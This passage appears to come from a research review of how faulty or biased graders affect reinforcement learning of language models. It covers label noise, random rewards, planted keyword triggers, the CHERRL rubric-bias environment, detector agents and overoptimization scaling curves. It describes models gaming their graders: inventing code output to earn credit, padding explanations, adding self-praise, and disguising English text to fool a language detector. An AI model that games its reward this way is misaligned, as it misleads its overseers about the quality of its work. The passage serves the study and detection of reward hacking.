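| Wrong label | A wrong answer from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rechecked | The trained model's most frequent wrong answer |
| Problems | 12,769 that the model had got wrong | 2,048 that the model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts |
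| Models (mathematics) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Several Qwen2.5 and Llama models |
| Scoring | One answer, without random sampling | Average over 16 sampled answers |
| Result up to 30% noise | Small but measurable loss | Close to clean in most settings |

Neither the choice of model nor the choice of label explains the disagreement. The Qwen2.5-Math models are among the most tolerant in the second study. When the label is a model's most frequent wrong answer, the model's answers match it more often than they would any other wrong label, so it should do more harm than an occasional mistake.

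Redundant training data is a more likely explanation. Rahman and colleagues also trained on only eight problems with clean labels, and for Qwen in mathematics this worked nearly as well as training on 2,048. If so few problems are enough, mislabelling 30% of the training set removes little that the model needs. The choice of problems may also matter, since their models could already solve every training problem some of the time. This gave right answers a better chance of spreading from correctly labelled problems to mislabelled ones. And if their original keys were incomplete, as in the first study, some of the supposedly wrong labels were right.

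The two studies may also have found similar losses and described them differently. Zhu and Kang measured a loss of 1.5 points at 10% noise, which is within the run-to-run variation in Plesner and colleagues' programming experiments. Rahman and colleagues show their results as curves, and a curve two points lower would look close to the clean one.

A decisive test would train the same models on the same problems, with both right and wrong labels rechecked, and repeat each setting several times. It would need a model rewarded only for format, to show how much of the gain depends on the labels. It would also need a run without the mislabelled problems, to separate the harm done by wrong labels from the effect of having fewer right ones.

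Rahman and colleagues found some evidence that earlier training accounts for the differences between models. With 70% wrong labels, reinforcement learning did not improve Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained the base version of the same model further, first on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. Reinforcement learning with the same noise then improved the model. When they used only one of the two training steps, it gave little or no improvement.

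### Errors that people made

Human annotators also make mistakes, and Zhu and Kang measured the effect on models trained to turn questions into database queries. They found errors in 372 (62%) of 600 training examples from BIRD, a widely used dataset. They corrected these errors and trained five models, ranging from 32 to 685 billion parameters, on both the original and corrected examples. Models trained on the original labels scored between 5.7 and 12.1 points lower on a separately corrected test set. This is better evidence about real answer keys than any experiment with artificial noise, but it can't show whether an error rate of 10% would matter.

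Cai and colleagues' correction for random errors didn't reliably help with either kind of wrong label, even though Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rates for the artificial noise. The correction applies the same formula to every problem, but a mislabelled problem with an active label has a negative J and would need an update in the opposite direction. An average error rate doesn't identify which problems those are.

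Zhu and Kang also tried labels that were random integers from 1 to 1,000, and the model fell between 6.7 and 27.8 points below its untrained level. This is more harm than the active/inactive distinction would lead us to expect, since the policy would rarely produce the chosen number. Accidental matches may be the cause. If only one response in a group of 16 matches the label, its advantage is almost +3.9, although its reasoning has nothing to do with the match. When nearly all other rewards are zero, these matches make up most of the signal.

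### Rewards that carry no information

Rewards can also be unrelated to the response. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. J is then 0 on every problem, so the theory predicts no systematic change. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy on MATH-500 nevertheless rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. Even for Qwen, most of the gain disappeared on AIME 2025, which was held after the model's release.

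Shao and colleagues also trained on supposedly wrong labels and came within five points of clean training on MATH-500. Zhu and Kang later rechecked these labels, and the ones that were actually correct probably contributed to the result. Correct labels don't explain the gains from random rewards, which don't depend on labels. Researchers have proposed three explanations for those gains.

Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which limits how far one batch can move a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 2% reaches the upper limit at 2.4%. A token at 90% would reach it only at 108%, so the limit never stops it from rising, but does stop it from falling below 72%. Random updates therefore favour what the model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in a style resembling code, and on this account strengthening that habit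 raises its accuracy.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination: the model had seen the test problems before reinforcement learning. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them, and Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On a new benchmark that the model could not have seen, correct rewards gave stable gains, but random rewards, inverted rewards and rewards for a common wrong answer did not. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers, where training appears to switch the model from reasoning to recall. Its tests count a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what the tests are meant to show.

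*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both accounts. It argues that the bias from clipping is too small to teach the model anything, and it reports gains in models outside the Qwen family and on training data it considers uncontaminated. It argues instead that clipping under random rewards mainly makes the policy's choices less varied, and that the gains depend on how strong the model already is. This would make sense if a strong model's preferred answer is usually right, since choosing it more often would then raise accuracy. The three explanations are compatible, and the studies differ too much in prompts, clipping and models to show how much each contributes.

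Grader errors could still do harm despite these results. If random rewards give 21.4 of the 29.1 points, the information in a correct grader adds only 7.7 points on that test. A grader that lost half its information might lower the score by about four points, which would be easy to miss, but the loss could be much larger on a test of unfamiliar problems. A policy trained on random or format-only rewards is a more useful baseline than the untrained model, because almost any training would bring some improvement.

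Random rewards also give the policy no pattern to exploit. A model that improves when trained on them may still collapse when a grader consistently rewards a keyword, as Egashira and colleagues found with planted triggers.

### Reconciling the results

Gupta and Joshi argue that most of the apparent contradictions among the 58 studies they surveyed come from comparing different kinds of error. For example, Plesner and colleagues concluded that an imperfect verifier is good enough after mainly flipping rewards at random, whereas Zhu and Kang concluded that noisy data is destructive after using wrong labels that matched the model's own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi attribute the large losses in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments to the training setup, and they leave open what causes the gains from random rewards.

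The survey groups wrong labels with errors that the policy cannot exploit. This fits the gradual decline in accuracy, without a sudden collapse, but the policy did earn a high reward by repeating its mistakes. It may be more accurate to say that each wrong key rewards a different answer. The policy can learn those answers one at a time, but no single trick works on every problem, and the particular answers are useless on a new test. The faulty reasoning behind them does carry over, as does the missed chance to learn something better.

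The survey's reconciliation also doesn't resolve the disagreement about moderate noise, because the studies on both sides used a model's own mistakes as labels. The survey doesn't cite the studies by Rahman and colleagues or Yang and colleagues.

The evidence comes from a narrow set of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Most tasks are mathematical, the trained models rarely exceed 32 billion parameters, and several central results rest on one run or one pairing of policy and grader. Contamination also casts doubt on any result from Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 or AIME 2024. Gupta and Joshi recommend that future studies use more than one model family, use problems newer than the model, and include random and format-only rewards for comparison.

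## Experiments that plant a known bias in the grader

A grader that gives credit for a keyword rewards the same habit on every problem, unlike a wrong answer key. Researchers study such graders by planting the bias themselves, so they can count how often the policy triggers it.

### Arithmetic with a faulty grader

Egashira and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers exactly, so the true score was always known. The researchers trained each model for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. At each step, the model wrote four answers to each of 64 new problems. They set the difficulty so that training with a perfect grader raised accuracy from about 20% to about 90%.

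The outcomes are classified by how true accuracy changes during training. In a delay, accuracy lags behind that of clean training but eventually reaches a similar level. In a plateau, it rises but settles at a lower level than in clean training. In a collapse, it falls, sometimes almost to zero. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 500 new problems, averaged over 16 answers to each.

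| Error added to the grader | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (untrained model) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 20% of right answers at random | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that set formulas on their own line | 85.2 | 93.0 |
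| Rejects right answers that don't | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the truth | 66.9 | 50.8 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues classify the runs with random errors and those with format-based rejections as delayed. Qwen's results fit that description, since it finished all of these runs within four points of its clean run. OLMo finished 13.5 points below its clean run when the grader rejected half of its right answers at random, so either the delay outlasted the 500 steps or the loss was permanent. It lost only 6.1 points when the grader accepted half of its wrong answers, although Youden's J is 0.5 in both cases. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts this order late in training, when false negatives slow learning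 most. Qwen's scores were in the opposite order, but only 1.9 points apart.

### Why false negatives mostly delay

A policy can avoid a systematic false negative by changing the feature of its answers that causes it. When the grader rejected answers with formulas on their own line, the policies first stopped formatting formulas that way and then learned from correct verdicts.

In the most extreme test, the grader rejected every answer that a language-detection program classified as English, so its false negative rate was close to 100% at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo kept writing English but added repetitive words that made the program misclassify the text. Both models then improved, though later than in the other runs. This grader did far less lasting damage than one that gave credit for the word "python".

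If a grader rejected every answer in one subject, including the correct ones, the policy could never earn a reward there and would learn nothing about that subject.

### Plateau and collapse

Training puts no such pressure on the policy to move away from a false positive. For a sum whose answer is 79.637, a tolerance of 10% accepts anything from about 71.7 to 87.6. By about step 50, the grader accepted nearly every wrong answer. Once all four answers to nearly every problem earn a reward of 1, the policy stops learning. It doesn't get worse, because getting close to the right number still takes roughly sound arithmetic. The 100% tolerance accepts a range ten times as wide, but the final scores were only two to four points lower.

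The two keyword graders follow identical rules, but "Certainly" stalled training while "python" ruined it. Policies trained with "Certainly" opened with that word and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. Those trained with "python" wrote a short program and made up its output. In one example, the made-up output was −33.054, but the correct answer was 79.637.

A policy whose score has plateaued may also still be able to solve the problems. After training with the "Certainly" grader, Qwen was less reliable on any single attempt, but it still found at least one right answer in 16 attempts on 90.0% of problems, compared with 91.0% after clean training. The gap was larger for OLMo, at 82.6% compared with 96.2%. Part of Qwen's improvement may have little to do with arithmetic, since making the untrained model's choice of words less random raised its score from 20.6% to 53.3%.

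Three repetitions of the main experiments with different random seeds gave the same classification, and so did two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model trained for 250 steps.

### Conditional advantage

To explain why two keywords had such different effects, Egashira and colleagues ask whether answers containing the trigger are better or worse than the alternatives. They define the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$ as

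$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y)$$

where $S_t$ is the set of sampled answers that contain the trigger and $A^*$ is the group-relative advantage that an exact grader would give. Suppose a policy writes four answers to each of two problems.

| Problem | Truly right? | Exact advantage | Trigger in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | +1.73 | "Certainly" |
| 1 | no | −0.58 | "Certainly" |
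| 1 | no | −0.58 | "python" |
| 1 | no | −0.58 | none |
| 2 | yes | +1.00 | "Certainly" |
| 2 | yes | +1.00 | "python" |
| 2 | no | −1.00 | "python" |
| 2 | no | −1.00 | none |

In this invented sample, the conditional advantage of "Certainly" is (1.73 − 0.58 + 1.00)/3, or 0.72. For "python" it is (−0.58 + 1.00 − 1.00)/3, or −0.19. Rewarding "Certainly" would therefore favour better-than-average answers, while rewarding "python" would favour below-average ones.

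They tested the idea on OLMo with about 60 three-word triggers, training one model per trigger for up to 300 steps. Each trigger appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. Four of the runs show the pattern.

| Trigger | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
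| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

Triggers with a positive conditional advantage generally led to a plateau, whether they were common or rare at the start, because training on correct answers also made them more common. When the conditional advantage was negative, the outcome depended on how common the trigger was at the start. With "Reason step by", which comes from the prompt, the policy ended up repeating the prompt over and over without answering. "Let me verify" has almost the same conditional advantage but was half as common. It faded, and the policy learned almost as if the grader were perfect.

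The results for those two phrases differ more than the idealized dynamics of the covariance argument would produce. Under those dynamics, accepted answers keep their relative proportions. OLMo starts with 16% right answers, so if all problems were alike, at least 56% of answers should end up right with "reason step by" and at least 73% with "let me verify". The actual figures were 2% and 89%.

The groups in which no answer contains the trigger may account for much of this. With four answers per group, "let me verify" appears in about 22% of groups and "reason step by" in about 42%. In the other groups the grader makes no mistakes, so training favours right answers and lowers the probability of phrases that tend to accompany wrong ones. Because the same parameters produce the answers to every problem, these updates also make the trigger rarer in answers to other problems. A rare trigger can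 therefore disappear before the policy has received many undeserved rewards for it.

These results depend on the starting policy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, never wrote "python" during training, and its accuracy rose as if the grader were clean. With "Certainly", it settled at a much lower plateau than the base models. It collapsed under near-miss tolerances, except when the tolerance was as small as 0.01%, probably because it could already give nearly correct answers, so rewarding them did not push it to improve.

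### When the trigger works only some of the time

When the grader credited wrong answers containing "python" only 80% of the time, neither model collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first but began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the policies did not exploit the error, and training was only slightly slower than with a clean grader.

The difference in reward between right and wrong answers that contain the trigger "python" helps to explain this. If the error occurs every time, both get a reward of 1, so the reward doesn't favour right answers. If it occurs 80% of the time, the wrong ones get 0.8 on average, 0.2 less than the right ones, so a policy that writes "python" in every answer can still improve by getting the sums right. At 50%, the difference is 0.5, and wrong answers with the trigger also stop getting more reward on average than ordinary answers once about half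 of the ordinary answers are right.

Some triggers are hard for the policy to hit. Egashira and colleagues also made graders that accepted any answer whose length fell within a certain range. The false positive rate usually stayed below 30%, and the bias only delayed training. Ranges around 300 tokens were easier to exploit, probably because the policy's answers naturally settle near that length.

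### The same wrong answer on many problems

A keyword grader rewards the same keyword on every problem. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested whether this consistency matters, independent of the number of errors. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems, which let them compute the probability of every possible answer. For each problem, the grader accepted the right answer and one wrong answer, and they varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

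At the start, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. When the grader accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, training reduced that share to 2.5%, because the grader penalized the answer on the other problems and all the problems shared parameters. When the grader accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, the share ended at an average of 16.0% across ten runs, with a range of 2% to 56%, and true accuracy averaged 84.0% instead of 97.4%. At a higher learning rate, the shared wrong answer spread in all ten runs. The effect disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the network.

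Li and colleagues then compared two repairs to a grader with both kinds of error, each removing the same number of wrongly accepted answers. Removing the shared wrong answer left true accuracy 8 points higher than removing the scattered ones, and 38 points higher at the larger learning rate. The training reward was at least 0.973 after either repair, so it did not reveal the difference. They planted the wrong answers through earlier supervised training and have not repeated the test on a language model, but their result is consistent with the milder damage from wrong answer keys, where the errors are scattered.

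### Fewer errors and a worse result

The near-miss experiment also shows that a grader with fewer errors can do more harm. Egashira and colleagues halved the accepted range so that the grader accepted near misses only above the right answer, or only below it. This one-sided range lies inside the symmetric one, so the grader makes fewer mistakes on the starting policy's answers and has a higher J. The policies still did worse with it, OLMo most of all, and accuracy could collapse where it had only plateaued with the symmetric range.

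Their explanation is that a one-sided range teaches the policy to overestimate or underestimate. For the sum whose answer is 79.637, with a tolerance of 10%, a policy that makes arithmetic errors in both directions is most likely to be accepted if its answers center on the middle of the range. The middle of the symmetric range is the right answer. The middle of the upper half, which runs from 79.6 to 87.6, is about 83.6, so that range rewards overestimating.

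Egashira and colleagues conclude that error rates measured before training are not enough to predict its outcome. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, think a different audit can predict it better. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain access-control decisions by naming the facts that determined each one, which a program could compute exactly. Before training, they gave each faulty grader pairs of explanations of known quality, counted how often it preferred the worse one, and noted whether its scores were too high or too low on average.

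One grader checked only whether the facts named in an explanation were sufficient to settle the decision. It ranked the worse explanation higher 21% of the time, and its scores were too high on average. The policy learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant facts, which this grader could not penalize. The grader's score ended at 0.94, while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training with an exact grader raised the true score to 0.87. Random misreadings of the named facts only weakened the training signal.

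In all ten replication runs, the grader that favored padding again produced a worse policy than exact rewards did, but the size of the loss did not replicate. The audit also depends on which explanations are chosen for testing. It could detect the grader's bias toward padding because its test pairs already included padded ones. An auditor who had not thought of padding could have missed the bias.

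### Using an exact grader part of the time

If an exact grader exists but is expensive, it can be used at only some steps. Egashira and colleagues tried alternating it with the faulty one. Using the exact grader at one step in ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays. With the "python" type of error, this schedule only slowed the collapse, and preventing the collapse required the exact grader at every second step.

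In most runs the policy kept producing the trigger, and the faulty grader's false positive rate still rose to nearly 100%. The policy learned to combine the trigger with correct work. The faulty grader then gave every answer the same reward, so training steps that used it had no effect, and the policy learned only from steps that used the exact grader. This is why the result looks like a delay. In a collapse, the faulty steps move the policy away from correct work before the next exact step.

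The less harmful errors therefore need less exact grading to remedy. Someone who doesn't know which kind of error a grader has would need to assume the worse case and use the exact grader half the time, which saves at most half the cost of using it every time.

### A planted bias in rubric grading

In the arithmetic experiments a keyword earned the full reward whatever the answer. A language model that grades essays or medical advice is more likely to add something for a feature it favours, on top of a score that still reflects quality. Wang and colleagues, whose equation splits a grader's score into true reward, bias and noise, built an environment called CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL) to control the bias term. One copy of the model Qwen3.5-27B scores each response against its rubric. Another looks for a single planted feature. The policy receives

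$$r_{\text{proxy}}=r_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,b$$

where $r_{\text{clean}}$ is the rubric score, between 0 and 1, $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the main runs. Because the two parts are recorded separately, researchers can see which one is rising.

The clean score is a proxy for true quality, though it still contains that grader's own noise and biases. Two of the researchers regraded responses from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the clean score by 0.095 on average.

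One set of experiments trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on VerInstruct (instruction-following tasks) and HealthBench (medical questions). Each run used a grader with a planted bias towards particular words, a warm closing phrase, praise of the response itself, or a fixed layout. The word bias rewarded terms such as "empower" on VerInstruct and closings such as "feel free" on HealthBench. The layout bias on VerInstruct rewarded responses in three parts.

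They dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring responses with the feature had both passed their thresholds. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result.

| Task | Planted bias | Exploitation began at step | Range over thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Closing phrase (tone) | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
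| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Closing phrase (tone) | never | – | – |
| HealthBench | Layout | never | – | – |

### What made discovery slow

The odds ratio in the table compares how often the feature appears in good and poor responses during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. Wang and colleagues count a response as good if its clean score is above 0.5. For example, the odds ratio would be 0.53 if 10% of good responses and about 17% of poor ones contained self-praise. Within each task, exploitation began later for features with lower odds ratios. Training on quality spreads features that are more common in good responses and holds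 back those that are more common in poor ones.

The odds ratio plays much the same role here as the conditional advantage does in the arithmetic experiments. Frequency seems to matter here too. The policy never exploited two of the biases, which Wang and colleagues attribute to rarity, since instruction-following answers seldom end with good wishes and medical answers seldom follow a rigid layout. They suggest that the policy might have found both with longer training. Only six runs have a dated onset, so the relation between odds ratio and delay is only suggestive, and rarity could also have contributed to the late start of self-praise.

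Exploitation usually spread quickly once it began. The layout bias was an exception, probably because the model had trouble producing the layout. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it produced the particular words every time, a warm closing in 98.7% of attempts, and self-praise in 95%, but the layout in only 66%.

The size of the bonus had less effect. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the start of exploitation from step 133 to step 70 for the word bias on HealthBench, and from step 316 to step 262 for the layout bias on VerInstruct. Even at the larger bonus, the layout took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of responses. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may partly explain the weaker effect, since it largely cancels the size of the bonus when the bonus is the main difference between responses in a group.

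The biases that took longest to spread did the most damage. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, and training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4. Training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1, while the word bias gave 44.4 and the tone bias 43.2. On IFBench, a separate test of instruction following, the untrained model scored 31.7, clean training gave 33.3, self-praise gave 23.7, and the other two exploited biases gave 27.3 each. A feature that tends to accompany poor responses takes longer to spread but does more harm once it has spread. The self-praise runs showed no sign of the problem through step 400.

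Unlike the "python" runs, no CHERRL run ended near zero. The bonus is the same for good and poor responses, so among responses with the feature, the better ones still earn more.

One general test, Arena-Hard, showed little harm. The self-praise model trained on VerInstruct even scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 after clean training. Wang and colleagues suspect that the language model that grades Arena-Hard rewards some of the same features. A second grader with similar biases can therefore hide the harm from biased training.

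### Finding the bias in the training log

CHERRL also supplies runs for testing detectors, since it is known when exploitation of the planted bias began in each run. Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent that reads the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores from a run, but not the clean score or the bonus. It compares early and late responses, picks out a feature that has become more common, and measures its frequency at different steps to narrow down when the rise began.

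| Detector | Runs detected | Total distance from the reference starts, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 120 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-397B | 6 of 6 | 167 |
| General coding agents (four models) | 6 of 6 | 198 to 420 |
| Monitor that reads one step at a time | 3 of 6 | 217 over the three detected |

The best agent was 82 steps late on the layout run, which accounted for most of its 120-step total, but it was still within the range given by the thresholds. A search cost about five cents. The monitor missed half the runs even when the researchers also gave it the scores, probably because a polite closing or a line of self-praise stands out only when it appears in response after response.

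This success is consistent with Moya and colleagues' proof that the training record alone can't guarantee detection, because the agent also uses general knowledge to recognize that a rising number of references to "empower" has little to do with answering the question. The agent was less accurate about the cause than about the timing. For example, it attributed the word bias on HealthBench to growing length, although it cited the "feel free" phrases as evidence. All six test runs contained exploitation, so they can't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

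### From planted biases to natural ones

Each main experiment planted one bias, but a natural grader may have several, and their effects don't simply add up. Egashira and colleagues combined the grader that credits "Certainly" with the one that rejects answers in English, with rejection taking precedence when both applied. Qwen switched to Chinese, stopped writing "Certainly" and was only delayed. OLMo collapsed completely, although neither error alone had made it collapse.

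Natural biases are also unknown in advance, and whether a policy finds them can depend on chance. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which the grader was a language model that favoured phrases announcing an argument, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". This resembles the "python" collapse, but nobody had planted the trigger. In another experiment they cite, five of ten runs with the same kind of grader collapsed, mostly to empty answers.

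Most importantly, CHERRL keeps the bonus as a separate number that researchers can subtract, whereas a natural grader's bias is mixed up with its judgement of quality. If a natural grader gives higher scores to longer medical answers, some of the difference may be deserved because longer answers cover more of the rubric, and some may come from a preference for length. Researchers can separate the two only with gold labels that are free of that preference.

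The experiments with planted biases also do not show how often natural graders cause a plateau or a collapse. The researchers chose their triggers, and in the three-word experiment they kept only phrases that the policy already used in 5% to 15% of its answers. A natural grader's errors may involve features that are much rarer or that appear in nearly every response from the start.

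## Overoptimization curves: proxy reward against gold labels

Tracking true quality throughout a training run takes so many gold labels that collecting them from people is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labelers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, then used each proxy as the grader for a policy. Because the gold model could score any response, they could plot both the proxy reward and the gold score throughout optimization. Several later studies use the same design.

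### A reward model in place of people

The gold model, from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, had 6 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences. For each comparison, the policy, usually a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, wrote two responses to a prompt, and the label always favoured the one with the higher gold score. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 comparisons, kept a tenth for testing, and trained graders of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

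They optimized against each grader with best-of-n sampling and with reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For reinforcement learning they used PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. They set the starting policy's average score to zero and measured gold scores in standard deviations.

One example is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. From 10 samples, a grader with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100 samples, it picked an answer about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, but averaged over many questions, the gold score rises smoothly to a peak and then falls as the number of samples grows, while the proxy score keeps rising.

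### The fitted curves

The curves use the square root of the KL divergence, $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, as the measure of optimization. For best-of-n the divergence follows directly from n:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The KL divergence is about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 samples. Its square root, $d$, is a natural scale because, if scores follow a normal distribution, the best of $n$ responses lies roughly $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, or $1.41d$, standard deviations above the mean. Under a perfect grader, the gold score would therefore rise almost in a straight line with $d$.

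Under the imperfect graders, two formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Both α and β are positive and are fitted to the data separately for each method. This β is not the weight of a KL penalty. The curve peaks where its slope is zero. The slope is $\alpha-2\beta d$ for best-of-n and $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta$ for reinforcement learning.

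| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the peak | $d=\alpha/2\beta$ | $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Whole gain lost | $d=\alpha/\beta$ | $d=e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at 1.25, when d = 2.5. That is a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 samples. At 60,000 samples the score is still 1.16, and losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion samples. With these coefficients, sampling past the peak wastes compute well before it lowers the gold score much.

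For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.79 when d is 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20, and returns to zero when d is 12.2. A training run can reach that point just by continuing, because the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps without a penalty.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it predicted the results up to 60,000. The evidence for the other formula is weaker, and its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small d. Both formulas also fall without limit as d grows, but a rubric score between 0 and 1 can't fall below 0.

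KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods, because reinforcement learning needed far more of it both to reach a given improvement and to overoptimize. When the gold score is plotted against the proxy score instead, the two methods look much more alike, although reinforcement learning reaches a somewhat higher peak.

### What moves the peak

With larger graders, the gold reward peaked later and higher. In reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted graders of every size, while β fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Because β appears in the exponent of the formula for the peak's position, a small reduction in β moves the peak a long way. In the example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

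More preference data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but the coefficients didn't follow a clean trend. Graders of all sizes did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but going through the same 2,000 four times didn't. Weak evidence suggested that graders with the same error on test comparisons were equally robust to optimization, whether their accuracy came from size or from data.

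Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at nearly the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not overoptimize sooner. It started from a higher gold score and gained less. The comparison covers only these two sizes.

Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty didn't change the gold score at a given KL divergence. The penalty determined where on the curve training stopped, so it worked like early stopping. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

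They also calculated the effect of collecting new labels and retraining the grader during the run. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, k rounds that each cover a distance d/k give a total gain of $k\,R(d/k)$. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, one round to d = 9 gains 1.1, and two rounds of 4.5 gain 3.6 in total. They did not test this projection and expect it to fail when the rounds become too short.

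### Reading the curve through Goodhart's law

Gao and colleagues interpret α and β with a classification of Goodhart effects by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant.

The earlier example of normally distributed quality and error shows the regressional effect, in which the gold score keeps rising but more slowly than the proxy score. The paper therefore links this effect to α, the slope of the early part of the curve. In that idealized example, α would be about 1 if quality and error had equal variance, compared with 1.41 for a perfect grader.

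The extremal effect occurs when optimization produces responses unlike those the grader learned from. For example, longer answers may always have been better in the training data, so the grader keeps rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in gold reward, and hence β, to this effect. Heavy-tailed errors could also cause a decline, but Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of them in the reward models they examined.

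A causal effect occurs when a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. This would look much like the regressional effect on the curve. In the adversarial effect, the policy manipulates the grader. Gao, Schulman and Hilton thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their formulas might not hold for stronger ones.

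These interpretations are plausible, but the experiments don't test them separately. The curve contains only total scores, and several combinations of errors could produce the same two coefficients.

### How label noise becomes a fixed bias

The errors in this experiment are repeatable, since a reward model of this kind gives the same response the same score every time. They arose because the reward models were too small, or were trained on too little data, to reproduce the gold model's preferences. Mislabelled comparisons were not a cause, because the labels always agreed with the gold model.

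Human labels contain random mistakes, and a reward model turns them into systematic ones. Suppose 100 comparisons in the training data pair an answer containing a table with an equally good answer without one. If annotators choose at random, one side will typically win about 55 times. If that side is the answers with tables, a reward model fitted in the usual way sets the difference in score to the log-odds of winning, log(55/45), or 0.20. It then adds 0.20 to the score of every answer with a table.

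Each annotator's mistake was random, but the policy now trains on a reward that consistently favors tables. Under the tilting formula with a KL penalty weight of 0.05, the share of answers with tables rises from 1% to 36%. A second reward model trained on new labels might well score answers without tables higher.

More data shrinks this bias. With 10,000 such comparisons, a typical chance result is 5,050 wins and a score difference of 0.02, which would raise the share of answers with tables to only about 1.5%. The mistakes also narrow the learned score difference between good and bad responses, as random grader errors do.

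Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, studied how label noise affects reward models. They trained five reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the data. In one condition they reversed 25% of the labels, to match the rate at which human annotators often disagree. The five models trained on these labels disagreed much more from the start. When a policy optimized their average score, the variance between their scores grew about 2.5-fold. With clean labels it grew almost threefold, but from a much smaller value.

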